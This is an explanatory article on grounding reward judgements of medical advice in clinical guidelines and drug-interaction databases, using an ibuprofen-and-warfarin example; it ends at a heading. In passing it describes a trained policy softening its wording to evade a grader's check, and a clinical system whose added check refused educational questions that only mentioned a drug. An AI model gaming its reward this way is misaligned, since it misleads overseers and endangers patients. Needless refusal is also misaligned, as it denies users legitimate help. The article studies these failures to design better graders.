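# Grounding reward judgements of medical advice in clinical guidelines and drug-interaction databases

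## Why correct medical advice depends on the patient, and how such advice is rewarded

Developers train language models to give medical advice partly by scoring their answers. A grader assigns each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often a human rater or a second model that imitates human raters. To produce a grounded reward, the grader instead checks the answer against an external reference, such as a clinical practice guideline (a published set of recommendations for a condition), a drug label or a database of drug interactions. How well this scoring works affects many people. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of over 40 million people a day who use ChatGPT for health questions.

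### One answer, two patients

Suppose two people with a sore knee ask a model what to take, and it tells both to "take ibuprofen 400 mg". That reply is fine for the first, a healthy 30-year-old, but dangerous for the second, who is 71, has reduced kidney function and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases on medication safety, introduces the problem with almost the same example.

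The danger of taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant is clear in population data but hard to see in a single conversation. Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and NSAIDs can make the stomach and gut bleed. Penner, Gavan and colleagues (2022), in *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk*, used British health records to compare 3,177 patients on oral anticoagulants (warfarin and its relatives or newer substitutes) who also received an NSAID prescription with 3,177 similar patients who did not. The average age was 70. While patients had both drugs, they had 20.5 gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 person-years, against 6.9 on the anticoagulant alone, a hazard ratio of 3.01 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 5.55). The analysis left out clotting-test results, so poorly controlled anticoagulation may explain part of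 the difference. Taken at face value, the difference is about 14 extra bleeds per 1,000 person-years. That is a lot for a painkiller, but a clinician could see many patients take the combination unharmed and conclude that it is safe. A separate concern is that NSAIDs can reduce blood flow through the kidneys.

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another or adds to its harm, as when ibuprofen is taken with warfarin. A contraindication is a condition or circumstance in which clinicians should not give a drug because the expected harm outweighs the benefit. Some interactions are serious enough to be contraindications, but many require only monitoring or a smaller dose. The patient profile is the set of facts these decisions depend on: age, organ function, pregnancy, allergies, conditions and current drugs. A judgement of an answer is patient-conditional if the same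 answer can be judged differently when the patient profile changes.

Khosravi and colleagues write Q for the prescription (the diagnosis, the drug, the dose) and P for the patient profile. An ordinary safety filter computes f(Q), a verdict of safe or unsafe, while a patient-conditional one computes f(P, Q). A grader of the form f(Q) has to give the 30-year-old and the 71-year-old the same verdict, however much pharmacology went into it, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding P to the input does not by itself solve this. When Khosravi and colleagues removed the profile from the input of models without special training, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that those models made little use of it.

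### How a score changes the model

The policy is the language model being trained. It produces an answer by sampling one word or part of a word at a time, with probabilities set by its parameters. The grader gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. The grader's purpose affects training only through this number, so if careful-sounding answers score well, the model learns to produce them whether or not they are right for the patient.

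Rewards often come from a reward model. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then guide the training of the policy. A reward model can score far more answers than any panel of physicians could read. But because it is trained to predict preferences, a good reward model would score the ibuprofen answer for the 71-year-old higher if the raters had preferred it.

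A verifiable reward uses a fixed check with a definite result instead of preferences. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the final answer equals the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) use this version as one part of their method in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. Khosravi and colleagues also use no reward model, since every case in their set has a label that a rule can compare with the output. A label can still be mistaken, because "verifiable" describes only the check.

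Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. A policy might tell the 71-year-old to avoid ibuprofen because of an allergy the patient does not have. That advice is right only by luck, and the policy may give the next warfarin patient the wrong advice. A process reward scores the reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Bhatt and Zitnik argue that medicine needs this because a recommendation depends on a series of conditional judgements about findings, contraindications and severity, and an error in any of them can change the outcome.

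Whatever their source, the rewards still have to change the policy's parameters. Much recent work does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *RM-R1* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, relies on a second trained network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer i then gets an advantage:

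advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here is the calculation for four answers to the 71-year-old, with made-up rewards. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.41.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen, names the warfarin and the kidneys | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.21 |
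| Advises against ibuprofen, names the warfarin only | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.73 |
| Suggests ibuprofen, adds "ask your doctor" | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.73 |
| Suggests ibuprofen 400 mg | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

The update raises the probability of the words in the top two answers and lowers it for the bottom two, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, if all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and their scores would not change the policy.

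This arithmetic compares answers only within one prompt, and so for one patient. If the score does not depend on the 71-year-old's warfarin, "take ibuprofen 400 mg" can rank first in the group for that patient, just as it does for the 30-year-old, and training will reinforce it for both.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose all four answers recommend ibuprofen and deserve 0, but the grader adds 0.02 to the one with the most assured tone. That answer's advantage is +1.73, which is larger than any in the table. A slight bias in the grader can therefore cause a full-sized update when the answers would otherwise get the same reward. Khosravi and colleagues divide by the spread of rewards over a whole batch of prompts, which should reduce this effect. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes GRPO as a method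 for verifiable rewards, but the formula works with any numerical rewards, including a reward model's scores.

### Why raters' intuition is a weak judge here

So the reward depends heavily on whether raters can tell the good answer from the bad one. The largest body of evidence on physicians as raters comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written criteria for grading a model's replies. Physicians marked whether a reply met each criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these marks, from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench itself reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, depending on the kind of criterion.

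These figures slightly overstate the physicians' consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Physicians marked "met" 77% of the time, and two people marking it at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so this is a reasonable rough comparison. By that measure, the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Missing information seems to contribute more to physicians' disagreement than a few unusually harsh or lenient graders do. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the marks. A separate panel process had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases without uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was unsettled. Where context was missing or the wording ambiguous, they split on 28.0%, and the odds of disagreement were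 2.55 times as high. In the ibuprofen example, raters who don't know that the patient takes warfarin have to make assumptions about the patient, and those assumptions may differ. However, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling in the patient's profile would leave most of it in place.

A rater can also see every relevant fact about a patient and still not know whether two drugs are safe to combine. In *Assessment of Physician's Knowledge of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2021) asked 618 physicians in China to classify 20 drug pairs without consulting references. On average, the physicians classified 33.4% of the pairs correctly, and only 15.1% of the contraindicated pairs. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier postal survey of prescribers in the United States, who averaged 42.7% correct. *Assessment of Knowledge and Attitudes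 Toward Potential Drug–Drug and Drug–Food Interactions* found that at least half of the health professionals at a hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, could correctly classify only six of 16 pairs.

The details of the Chinese survey are more telling than its average. On every pair in the published results, between 54% and 64% of physicians chose "may be used together but with monitoring", whatever the correct answer was. Most respondents seem to have had a default, and the particular drugs barely moved it. As a source of rewards, that habit would favour a mild caution on everything, too weak for the contraindicated pairs and a push towards over-warning on the harmless ones. It is fair to object that a physician who grades model answers can look things up, and that the survey forbade it. But a rater who looks things up is already doing by hand what a grounded reward does by program. (The survey's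 answer key was itself an interaction database, Lexi-Interact.)

A reply's tone also affects whether raters notice its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a reply was assertive. When the experimenters made replies less assertive, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary replies, while expert annotators found fewer. That experiment was not specific to medicine, but Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, with 300 lay participants across three experiments. Four physicians first judged the accuracy of a language model's answers to patients' questions. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors, and many said they would follow them. Experts' ratings also depended on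 more than content, since they rated the model's answers higher when they did not know the source.

Expert raters can disagree widely even when they share a rubric. In a mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, three certified psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric and shared instructions to rate 360 replies from four language models on eight factors. Their reliability, measured as an intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects the replies and not the raters), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply can do the most damage. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist held a coherent view of good care. One put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture, so an average of their scores would not represent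 any of their views.

Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and mental health is close to a worst case because often no reference can settle which reply is better. But two physicians who disagree about the ibuprofen question can check a drug label.

Some evidence suggests that raters agree more when they have something to check against. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians grade five models' answers to each of 200 questions, with the reference answer on the screen and without discussion or calibration. Their average pairwise Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.612. The same rough calculation as before puts the HealthBench physicians at around 0.36. The whole difference can't be credited to the reference answer, because the German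 questions came from medical students' flashcards, each with one blank to fill, and are much easier to grade than open advice to a patient. The same physicians agreed poorly on how hard the questions were, a judgement for which they had no reference.

### Looking the matter up

A grounded reward takes the deciding facts from the patient profile and the deciding rule from a reference. For the 71-year-old, the grader looks up ibuprofen with warfarin and ibuprofen in reduced kidney function, and marks down any answer that still recommends the drug. Finding the right entry for a patient takes several steps, each of which can fail. Where the reference gives a definite label, the reward is also verifiable. The result no longer depends on what a rater remembers, and a confident tone should not raise the reward. But a lookup cannot supply a fact missing from the profile, and it would not have resolved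 the three psychiatrists' disagreement.

How much rewards grounded in guidelines and databases improve on raters' judgements depends on how many unsafe answers they penalize and how many safe answers they penalize by mistake. It also depends on what happens when the reference is unclear or wrong. A rater's mistake affects one comparison among thousands, but a wrong database entry produces the same wrong reward every time the drug comes up, so the policy learns the error.

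## What drug references and guidelines record

Several kinds of reference apply to the 71-year-old who asked about ibuprofen. A drug label describes ibuprofen's general risks, an interaction checker covers taking it with warfarin, and a dosing reference covers its use in people with reduced kidney function. Prescribing criteria for older people cover both the warfarin and kidney dangers. Each reference is incomplete, and a grader cannot penalize an answer for ignoring a danger that the grader's reference omits.

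### Drug labels and structured databases

In the United States, the manufacturer of a prescription drug writes its official label, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. According to the FDA, the label includes indications (the conditions the drug treats), dosage, contraindications, warnings and precautions, adverse reactions, drug interactions and use in specific populations. Some labels open with a boxed warning about the most serious risks.

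A program can get labels from openFDA, the agency's public data service, which converts them to a machine-readable format and updates them weekly, according to openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview*. Each section becomes a named field, and openFDA's *Searchable Fields* lists boxed_warning and adverse_reactions among them. The fields contain ordinary prose, and the 700 labels collected in *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) average about 7,700 tokens (words or parts of words). A grader can therefore fetch ibuprofen's warnings at once, but a person or model still has to read them and decide whether they apply to the patient.

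Structured databases record links instead of prose. DrugCentral links a drug to a condition and marks the link as an indication, a contraindication or an off-label use, meaning a use that regulators have not approved. PrimeKG, a research database that merges 20 medical resources, takes its drug–disease links from DrugCentral. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) reports 9,388 indications and 30,675 contraindications in PrimeKG. DrugBank focuses on pharmacology, such as the proteins a drug acts on and the enzymes that break it down, and briefly describes each drug interaction. DDInter covers drug interactions, with a severity level, a mechanism and management advice.

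A program can check a link in a knowledge graph far more easily than a paragraph, but the link can't include qualifications. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) builds a test question about an 83-year-old in intensive care from PrimeKG's record that kidney disease contraindicates vancomycin, an antibiotic. Doctors often give vancomycin to patients with kidney disease, adjusting the dose and using blood tests to check the drug's level. A grader that took the record literally would penalize an answer recommending this.

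### Interaction checkers

An interaction checker takes a list of drugs and returns the recorded interactions between them, usually with a rating. Lexicomp, a commercial checker, rates each pair with a letter from A to X. Pinkoh, Rodsiri and Wainipitapong (2023) explain what each letter means in *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026) matched Lexicomp's letters to the categories in Micromedex, another commercial database, and the herbal edition of Stockley's so that they could compare the three.

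| Lexicomp | Meaning of the letter | Micromedex | Stockley's (herbal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Avoid the combination; the risk outweighs the benefit | Contraindicated | Contraindicated |
| D | Consider changing the therapy after assessing the patient | Major | Severe |
| C | Monitor; the benefit usually outweighs the risk | Moderate | Moderate |
| B | No action needed | Minor | Mild |
| A | No known interaction | Unknown | Nothing expected |

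The rows match only roughly, because Lexicomp's letters rank interactions by what the clinician should do, while Micromedex's categories depend more on the harm. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* (Meakleartmongkol, Tangpanithandee and colleagues, 2023) defines Micromedex's "major" interactions as those that may threaten life or require medical intervention to prevent serious harm, "moderate" ones as those that may worsen the patient's condition or require a change in therapy, and "minor" ones as those with limited effects. An interaction that could kill but that monitoring reliably controls might therefore be "major" in Micromedex and a C in Lexicomp, without either being wrong.

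The rating is only one field of an entry. Here is the entry for gemfibrozil and simvastatin, two drugs that lower blood fats, from the details Pinkoh and colleagues give:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Gemfibrozil inhibits OATP1B1, a transport protein, and CYP2C8, an enzyme |
| Clinical effect | Higher risk of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) from simvastatin |
| Severity | X in Lexicomp, "major" in Drugs.com |
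| Management | Do not combine |

A grader needs the management field as well as the rating. Drugs.com has only three rating levels, and it rates lamotrigine with valproate (two epilepsy drugs) as "major", although its advice for that pair is to adjust the dose. A reward based on the rating alone would treat a combination that needs a smaller dose the same as one that nobody should take.

Micromedex also grades the evidence for each interaction, separately from its severity. "Excellent" means that controlled studies have established the interaction. "Good" means that the evidence strongly suggests it but such studies are lacking. "Fair" means either that the documentation is poor but clinicians suspect the interaction on pharmacological grounds, or that the documentation is good but only for a similar drug. When Meakleartmongkol and colleagues checked 60 drugs commonly prescribed in long COVID,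 Micromedex returned 271 interactions. It rated 70% of them contraindicated or major, yet 56% had only "fair" documentation. The more severe interactions tended to have better evidence, but a grader that ignores the evidence grade will penalize some answers for interactions that are only suspected.

The ratings apply to pairs of drugs, not to patients, so a D rating in Lexicomp means that the patient should be assessed but cannot replace that assessment. Phan and colleagues found that all four databases they searched lacked several medicinal plants in common use in Vietnam. They classified such plants as "not evaluable", and a grader should likewise distinguish "no entry" from "no interaction".

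### Dosing references, criteria for older people and guidelines

The advice in dosing references depends on facts about the patient. For kidney impairment, they give a dose for each range of kidney function, often measured as estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. The US label for metformin, a common diabetes drug, contraindicates it below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. Entries for liver impairment often use the Child-Pugh classes, A to C, which are based on blood tests and signs such as fluid in the abdomen.

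The Beers Criteria, from the American Geriatrics Society, list drugs that people aged 65 or over should generally avoid. Each entry gives a rationale, a recommendation, the strength of that recommendation and the quality of the evidence. One entry recommends avoiding NSAIDs when creatinine clearance, another measure of kidney function, is below 30. STOPP, a similar European list, includes NSAIDs taken with an anticoagulant, and its second version also includes NSAIDs taken at an eGFR below 50. If the 71-year-old's kidney function is 40 on both measures, STOPP's kidney criterion applies but the Beers one does not. START, STOPP's companion list, names treatments that older patients should be getting but often are not. A grader that checks only for dangerous drugs would miss these omissions.

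A recommendation in a clinical practice guideline has several fields too. In the 2022 guideline on diabetes in chronic kidney disease from KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, the one on metformin breaks down as follows:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Patients | Type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease |
| Threshold | eGFR of 30 or above |
| Action | Treat with metformin |
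| Strength | 1, "we recommend" (2 would be "we suggest") |
| Quality of evidence | B, moderate (the scale runs from A, high, to D, very low) |
| Management | Monitor kidney function; reduce the dose below an eGFR of 45 |

The strength and evidence grade of a KDIGO recommendation apply to the recommended action. The management advice comes from accompanying practice points, which KDIGO does not grade. A grader built only from the graded recommendation would therefore accept a full dose of metformin at an eGFR of 35. Guidelines also go out of date, so each entry needs a date as well as a grade.

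### Open and licensed sources

The most accessible sources do not always have the most usable advice. Anyone can query FDA labels through openFDA or download them from DailyMed, a National Library of Medicine site (openFDA, 2014). DrugCentral is also open, and researchers can use DDInter without a subscription. DrugBank gives academics access on non-commercial terms and sells licences to companies. Lexicomp requires a subscription, and Meakleartmongkol and colleagues used Micromedex through their university's licence. Drugs.com is free to read, but it draws on other databases, including Micromedex, and permission to read a page does not imply permission to copy it into a training system.

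Licence terms matter because training consults the reference far more often than a clinician does. With 10,000 prompts and eight sampled answers to each, one pass produces 80,000 answers to check. A subscription for clinicians may not permit that much use, so a developer would probably have to negotiate separate terms. Even then, the developer might be unable to publish the entries behind the rewards, so outsiders could not check whether a penalty came from a bad answer or an error in the reference. Open sources avoid both problems, but a grader that relies on free text must first find the danger described in it.

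### How often the text contains the contraindication

Rayeed and colleagues measured how often text about a drug names its indications and contraindications. They took 574 drugs from PrimeKG and drew three indications and three contraindications for each, giving 1,722 of each type. They then searched each drug's Wikipedia article, up to 40 PubMed abstracts and, for the 472 drugs that had one, the FDA label. They counted a fact as "named" if the text contained the disease's name or a synonym.

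Famous drugs have longer articles, so a simple comparison could confuse a drug's popularity with the kind of fact. The study avoids this by comparing each drug with itself. For one drug, let a and b be the numbers of named and unnamed indications, c and e the numbers of named and unnamed contraindications, and n the total. The pooled odds ratio is

odds ratio = (sum over drugs of a × e ÷ n) ÷ (sum over drugs of b × c ÷ n)

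If a text mentions two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications, that drug adds 4/6 to the top of the ratio and 1/6 to the bottom. A ratio of 1 would mean that texts mention both kinds of fact equally often.

| Source | Indications named | Contraindications named | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
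| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| FDA label, whole | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
| FDA label, matching section only | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

Drawing half of the PubMed abstracts from a query about adverse effects and contraindications raised the share of contraindications named by only 1.2 percentage points over a general search. Papers on toxicity apparently seldom list the existing conditions that make a drug unsafe.

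Rayeed and colleagues found that contraindications were less likely than indications to appear in prose, even in a regression that held the number of facts per drug constant. They needed this control because PrimeKG has about three times as many contraindications as indications, and no article could list them all. The gap on Wikipedia was 13.9 points where a drug had three to five facts of the given kind, but only 1.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, where it had 13 or more. Most of the sampled contraindications belong to that last group.

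The last row of the table shows a problem for graders that rely on the label's Contraindications section, the obvious place to look. That section contained only 2.6% of the contraindications, while the whole label contained 22.9%. The others found in the label were in the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions, the adverse reactions and the section on specific populations. Four annotators read 50 of the sections in which the search had found nothing. They reached a majority verdict on 49, and in 45 of those they agreed that the condition was absent.

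That result depends partly on what PrimeKG calls a contraindication. The annotators classed 82% to 83% of the sentences naming a contraindicated disease as warnings or precautions, and only 10% to 11% as prohibitions. Many of the "missing" entries are therefore not contraindications in the strict sense, and the Contraindications section is right to omit them. PrimeKG's entries can also be more specific than the label. For example, ciprofloxacin's boxed warning mentions myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, while PrimeKG lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". A clinician would easily connect the two, but the study does not count them as a match.

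### What language models know without the reference

A language model that grades medical advice from memory, without a lookup, may not know the relevant contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on 600 indications and 600 contraindications, with five options per question. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 49.8% for the one with 14 billion. Accuracy on contraindications rose from 22.2% to 27.2%, where guessing would give 20%. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that the models had too few written safety facts to learn from. This is plausible, but they did not have the models' training text and so could show only a correlation.

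In a harder version, the wrong options were mostly closely related diseases and the models could also choose "not enough information". Three models from different families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered from memory and then with a retrieved passage. When the passage named the disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models use facts about safety just as well as facts about benefits when a passage supplies them.

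The accuracy levels make that conclusion doubtful. With the answer in the passage, the three models averaged 88% on indications and about 46% on contraindications. They had much more room to improve on contraindications and still got most of them wrong. The wording may explain some of this, because the question asked which patients must not receive the drug, while the passage often contained only a warning. A careful reader might hesitate to choose the answer marked correct.

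Next, the experimenters replaced the prose passage with one from the FDA label. The label named the condition, and so contained the answer, for 135 of the 346 contraindication questions (39%). On those, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%, a gain of 15.8 points (95% interval 8.6 to 23.2). On the other 211, it fell by 4.9 points. Over all the contraindication questions, the gain was 3.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

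The passages were also easier to find than they would be for a chatbot, because the experimenters extracted the text around mentions of the correct disease. This is less of a problem for a grader, which has the patient's list of conditions and can search the label for each one.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and no published test of frontier models appears to compare indications with contraindications in this way. The closest is FDARxBench, in which Xiong and colleagues wrote questions from FDA labels with the help of FDA reviewers. It covers doses, interactions and much else besides contraindications. A language model judged the answers to the factual questions:

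| Model | From memory | With the right passage | With the whole label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 81% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 82% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 78% | 53% |

These scores probably understate the models' accuracy somewhat, since the judge could mark down a correct answer for containing more than the reference. Even so, large models from late 2025 and early 2026 lacked most of the information in the labels, and giving them the right passage more than doubled their accuracy. Giving them the whole label instead lost over half of that gain, and accuracy fell as labels grew longer. A grader should therefore search the whole label but pass on only the relevant part.

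A model may fail to apply even a good reference to the patient. *RxEval* (2026) includes cases where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked patient facts stated in the prompt, and *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) found that models often kept a risk judgement after the patient fact supporting it was no longer present.

### Choosing a source for the grader

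Whether a grader can find a contraindication depends on which source it searches. Of 100 contraindications in PrimeKG, a grader that searches Wikipedia and PubMed for the condition by name would find about 16. One that reads only the label's Contraindications section would find about three, and one that reads the whole label would find about 23. Combining the whole label with Wikipedia and PubMed would find 27. A grader that queries DrugCentral would find all 100, but only because the study took its list from there, so the figures don't measure how many real dangers DrugCentral lacks.

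Structured databases and drug labels can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A database can identify which of the patient's conditions are a concern, and the label can then show whether the patient must avoid the drug, take a smaller dose or have a blood test. If neither has an entry, the grader has learned nothing about safety. If it treats the failed search as a pass, a policy that ignores a danger will earn the same reward as one that gives safe advice.

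## Matching an answer and a patient to the right reference entry

References index their entries by drug, and often by a condition or a laboratory value. A chatbot's answer is a few sentences of advice to someone who has described themselves in their own words. To look up the advice, a grader has to extract the drugs, doses and actions that the answer recommends, convert each drug name to a standard identifier, extract the patient's facts, query the references, and decide which returned entries apply to this patient. If each of these five steps were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 77% of the time.

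The example answer for these steps is again "take ibuprofen 400 mg". The first patient is a healthy 30-year-old who takes no other drugs. The second is a 71-year-old man who weighs 75 kg, takes warfarin and has an eGFR of 42.

### Reading the answer

For both patients, the extracted record lists ibuprofen, a 400 mg dose and the action "recommend", but no frequency. The US over-the-counter label allows 400 mg at a time and no more than 1,200 mg a day, so the grader can check the single dose but not the daily total.

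Other answers are harder to parse. "You could consider ibuprofen" names the same drug with a weaker verb. If the extractor keeps only firm instructions, the policy can avoid the check by softening its wording, and training will reinforce that. If the extractor counts every mention, it will penalize "don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" as a recommendation of ibuprofen. So the action field must distinguish between recommending, suggesting, advising against and merely mentioning a drug. It must also keep any condition on the advice, such as "unless you take a blood thinner".

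The next step is to give each drug one identifier. RxNorm, a naming system from the US National Library of Medicine, links brands such as Advil and Motrin to the ingredient ibuprofen. Some products need more than one lookup because they combine ingredients. Advil Cold & Sinus, for example, contains ibuprofen and a decongestant. Sometimes the text doesn't name a drug, as in 43.1% of the side-effect reports that *AskGLP1* (2026), a system built on patients' accounts of a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, extracted from Reddit. The system could often infer the drug from the forum's topic. A grader given only "an anti-inflammatory from the pharmacy" has no forum topic to use, but it can still check the entries that cover NSAIDs as a class.

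Language models extract drug names well and doses poorly. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what nine models extracted from patients' posts about psychiatric drugs with physicians' annotations. They scored the models by F1, which penalizes both missed items and false finds and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.969 on drug names, but the nine scored between 0.523 and 0.751 on doses. A chatbot probably writes doses more tidily than patients do, so these figures are a better guide to how well a grader would read the patient's messages than the chatbot's answers.

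### Reading the patient

The 30-year-old's profile lists an age but no conditions or drugs, while the 71-year-old's lists his age, weight, warfarin and eGFR. The grader can miss an over-the-counter drug because people may not think of a pharmacy painkiller as medication. If the 30-year-old already takes Aleve, which contains the NSAID naproxen, ibuprofen would be a second NSAID.

Patients may also name only the family a condition belongs to, such as "kidney trouble", which doesn't match the wording of an entry for chronic kidney disease. A medical vocabulary only partly solves this. A program can safely move up from "stage 3 kidney disease" to "kidney disease", because an entry for a family of conditions applies to every member, but moving down from "kidney trouble" to a particular stage would be a guess. Additional conditions are also harder to extract than the primary one, and all nine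 models in the comparison by Yu and colleagues did worse on them.

A grader needs the unit of each measurement as well as the number. A blood creatinine of 152 µmol/L equals 1.72 mg/dL, so a grader that confuses the two units is wrong by a factor of 88. In *Unknown is not normal*, a study of clinical risk scores, Vera Zúñiga (2026) guards against such errors by having the language model only mark each fact as present, absent or unknown and copy the words that support it. Ordinary code then converts the units, rejects implausible values and resets a fact to "unknown" if the quoted words do not appear in the note.

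### Which entries fire

The grader now checks each drug against other drugs (ibuprofen with warfarin, for example) and against the patient's medical conditions and age, and checks each dose against the patient's organ function. For ibuprofen, it also searches for entries on NSAIDs, since many entries cover the whole class. An entry applies if its criteria hold for the patient.

| Entry | Fires if | 30-year-old | 71-year-old |
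|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter label, stomach bleeding | Aged 60 or over, or on a blood thinner | No | Yes |
| Interaction checker, ibuprofen with warfarin | Takes warfarin | No | Yes |
| STOPP, NSAID with an anticoagulant | Older patient on an anticoagulant | No | Yes |
| STOPP (version 2), NSAID and kidneys | Older patient with eGFR below 50 | No | Yes |
| Beers, NSAID and kidneys | Aged 65 or over, creatinine clearance below 30 | No | No |
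| Over-the-counter label, daily limit | More than 1,200 mg a day | Unknown | Unknown |

The answer for the 30-year-old passes, except that it doesn't state the daily dose. For the 71-year-old, four entries match, but three of them concern bleeding, so they describe only two dangers. A grader that subtracted a penalty for each entry would count the bleeding three times.

The Beers entry doesn't fire, but this depends on his weight. Creatinine clearance in men is usually estimated with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

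creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

A 71-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.72 has an eGFR of about 42. His creatinine clearance is also 42 if he weighs 75 kg, but if he weighs 50 kg it is 28 and the Beers entry would apply. A grader that used eGFR in the Beers rule instead of creatinine clearance would miss this. Which weight to use is also open to dispute. Vera Zúñiga's own Cockcroft–Gault code reproduced only 51% of the labels in MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculation, because the benchmark switches between actual, ideal and adjusted weight.

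Code should make the numerical comparisons. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, the models that kept outdated risk judgements often did so even after acknowledging the changed fact. Code that compares 42 with 50 can't make that mistake, but it also can't interpret a label instruction for patients with kidney disease to ask a doctor first.

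### A table written by hand

The simplest version of this lookup is a table short enough to type. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe one inside a system that answers clinicians' questions. When the system writes a prescription, a discharge handout or a similar document, it checks the drug against the patient's state and either refuses or adds a warning. The main entries are:

| Drug | Patient state |
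|---|---|
| Loperamide (for diarrhoea) | Fever |
| NSAIDs | Gastrointestinal bleeding |
| ACE inhibitors (for blood pressure) | Pregnancy |
| Isotretinoin (for acne) | Pregnancy |
| Succinylcholine (a muscle relaxant) | High blood potassium |
| MMR vaccine | Weakened immune system |
| Beta blockers | Uncontrolled asthma |
| Oil | In an infant's ear |

The list also includes a few specialist facts, such as the correct interval between injections of an HIV drug. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who both work for the company that makes the system, credit the check with a gain of 2.2 percentage points on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' conversations. That gain is about the size of the sampling error in a single score. When they applied the check to every kind of task, the score fell by 13.8 points because the system refused educational questions that merely mentioned a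 drug. The size of that fall is uncertain because the trial had only 50 cases. In another of their 50-case trials, one change raised the score by 3.4 points, but the same change lowered it by 2.5 points on the full set.

This table would allow "take ibuprofen 400 mg" for both patients. It pairs NSAIDs with bleeding that has already occurred, but not with warfarin or reduced kidney function. The published entries contain no pairs of interacting drugs, thresholds for organ function, severity ratings, evidence grades or dates. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a study of NHS medication reviews in which the main failure was applying guidelines without regard to the patient's context, and rules this coarse make the same failure more likely. The table also cannot record that a patient's pregnancy status has not been mentioned.

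### When the prompt leaves out the deciding fact

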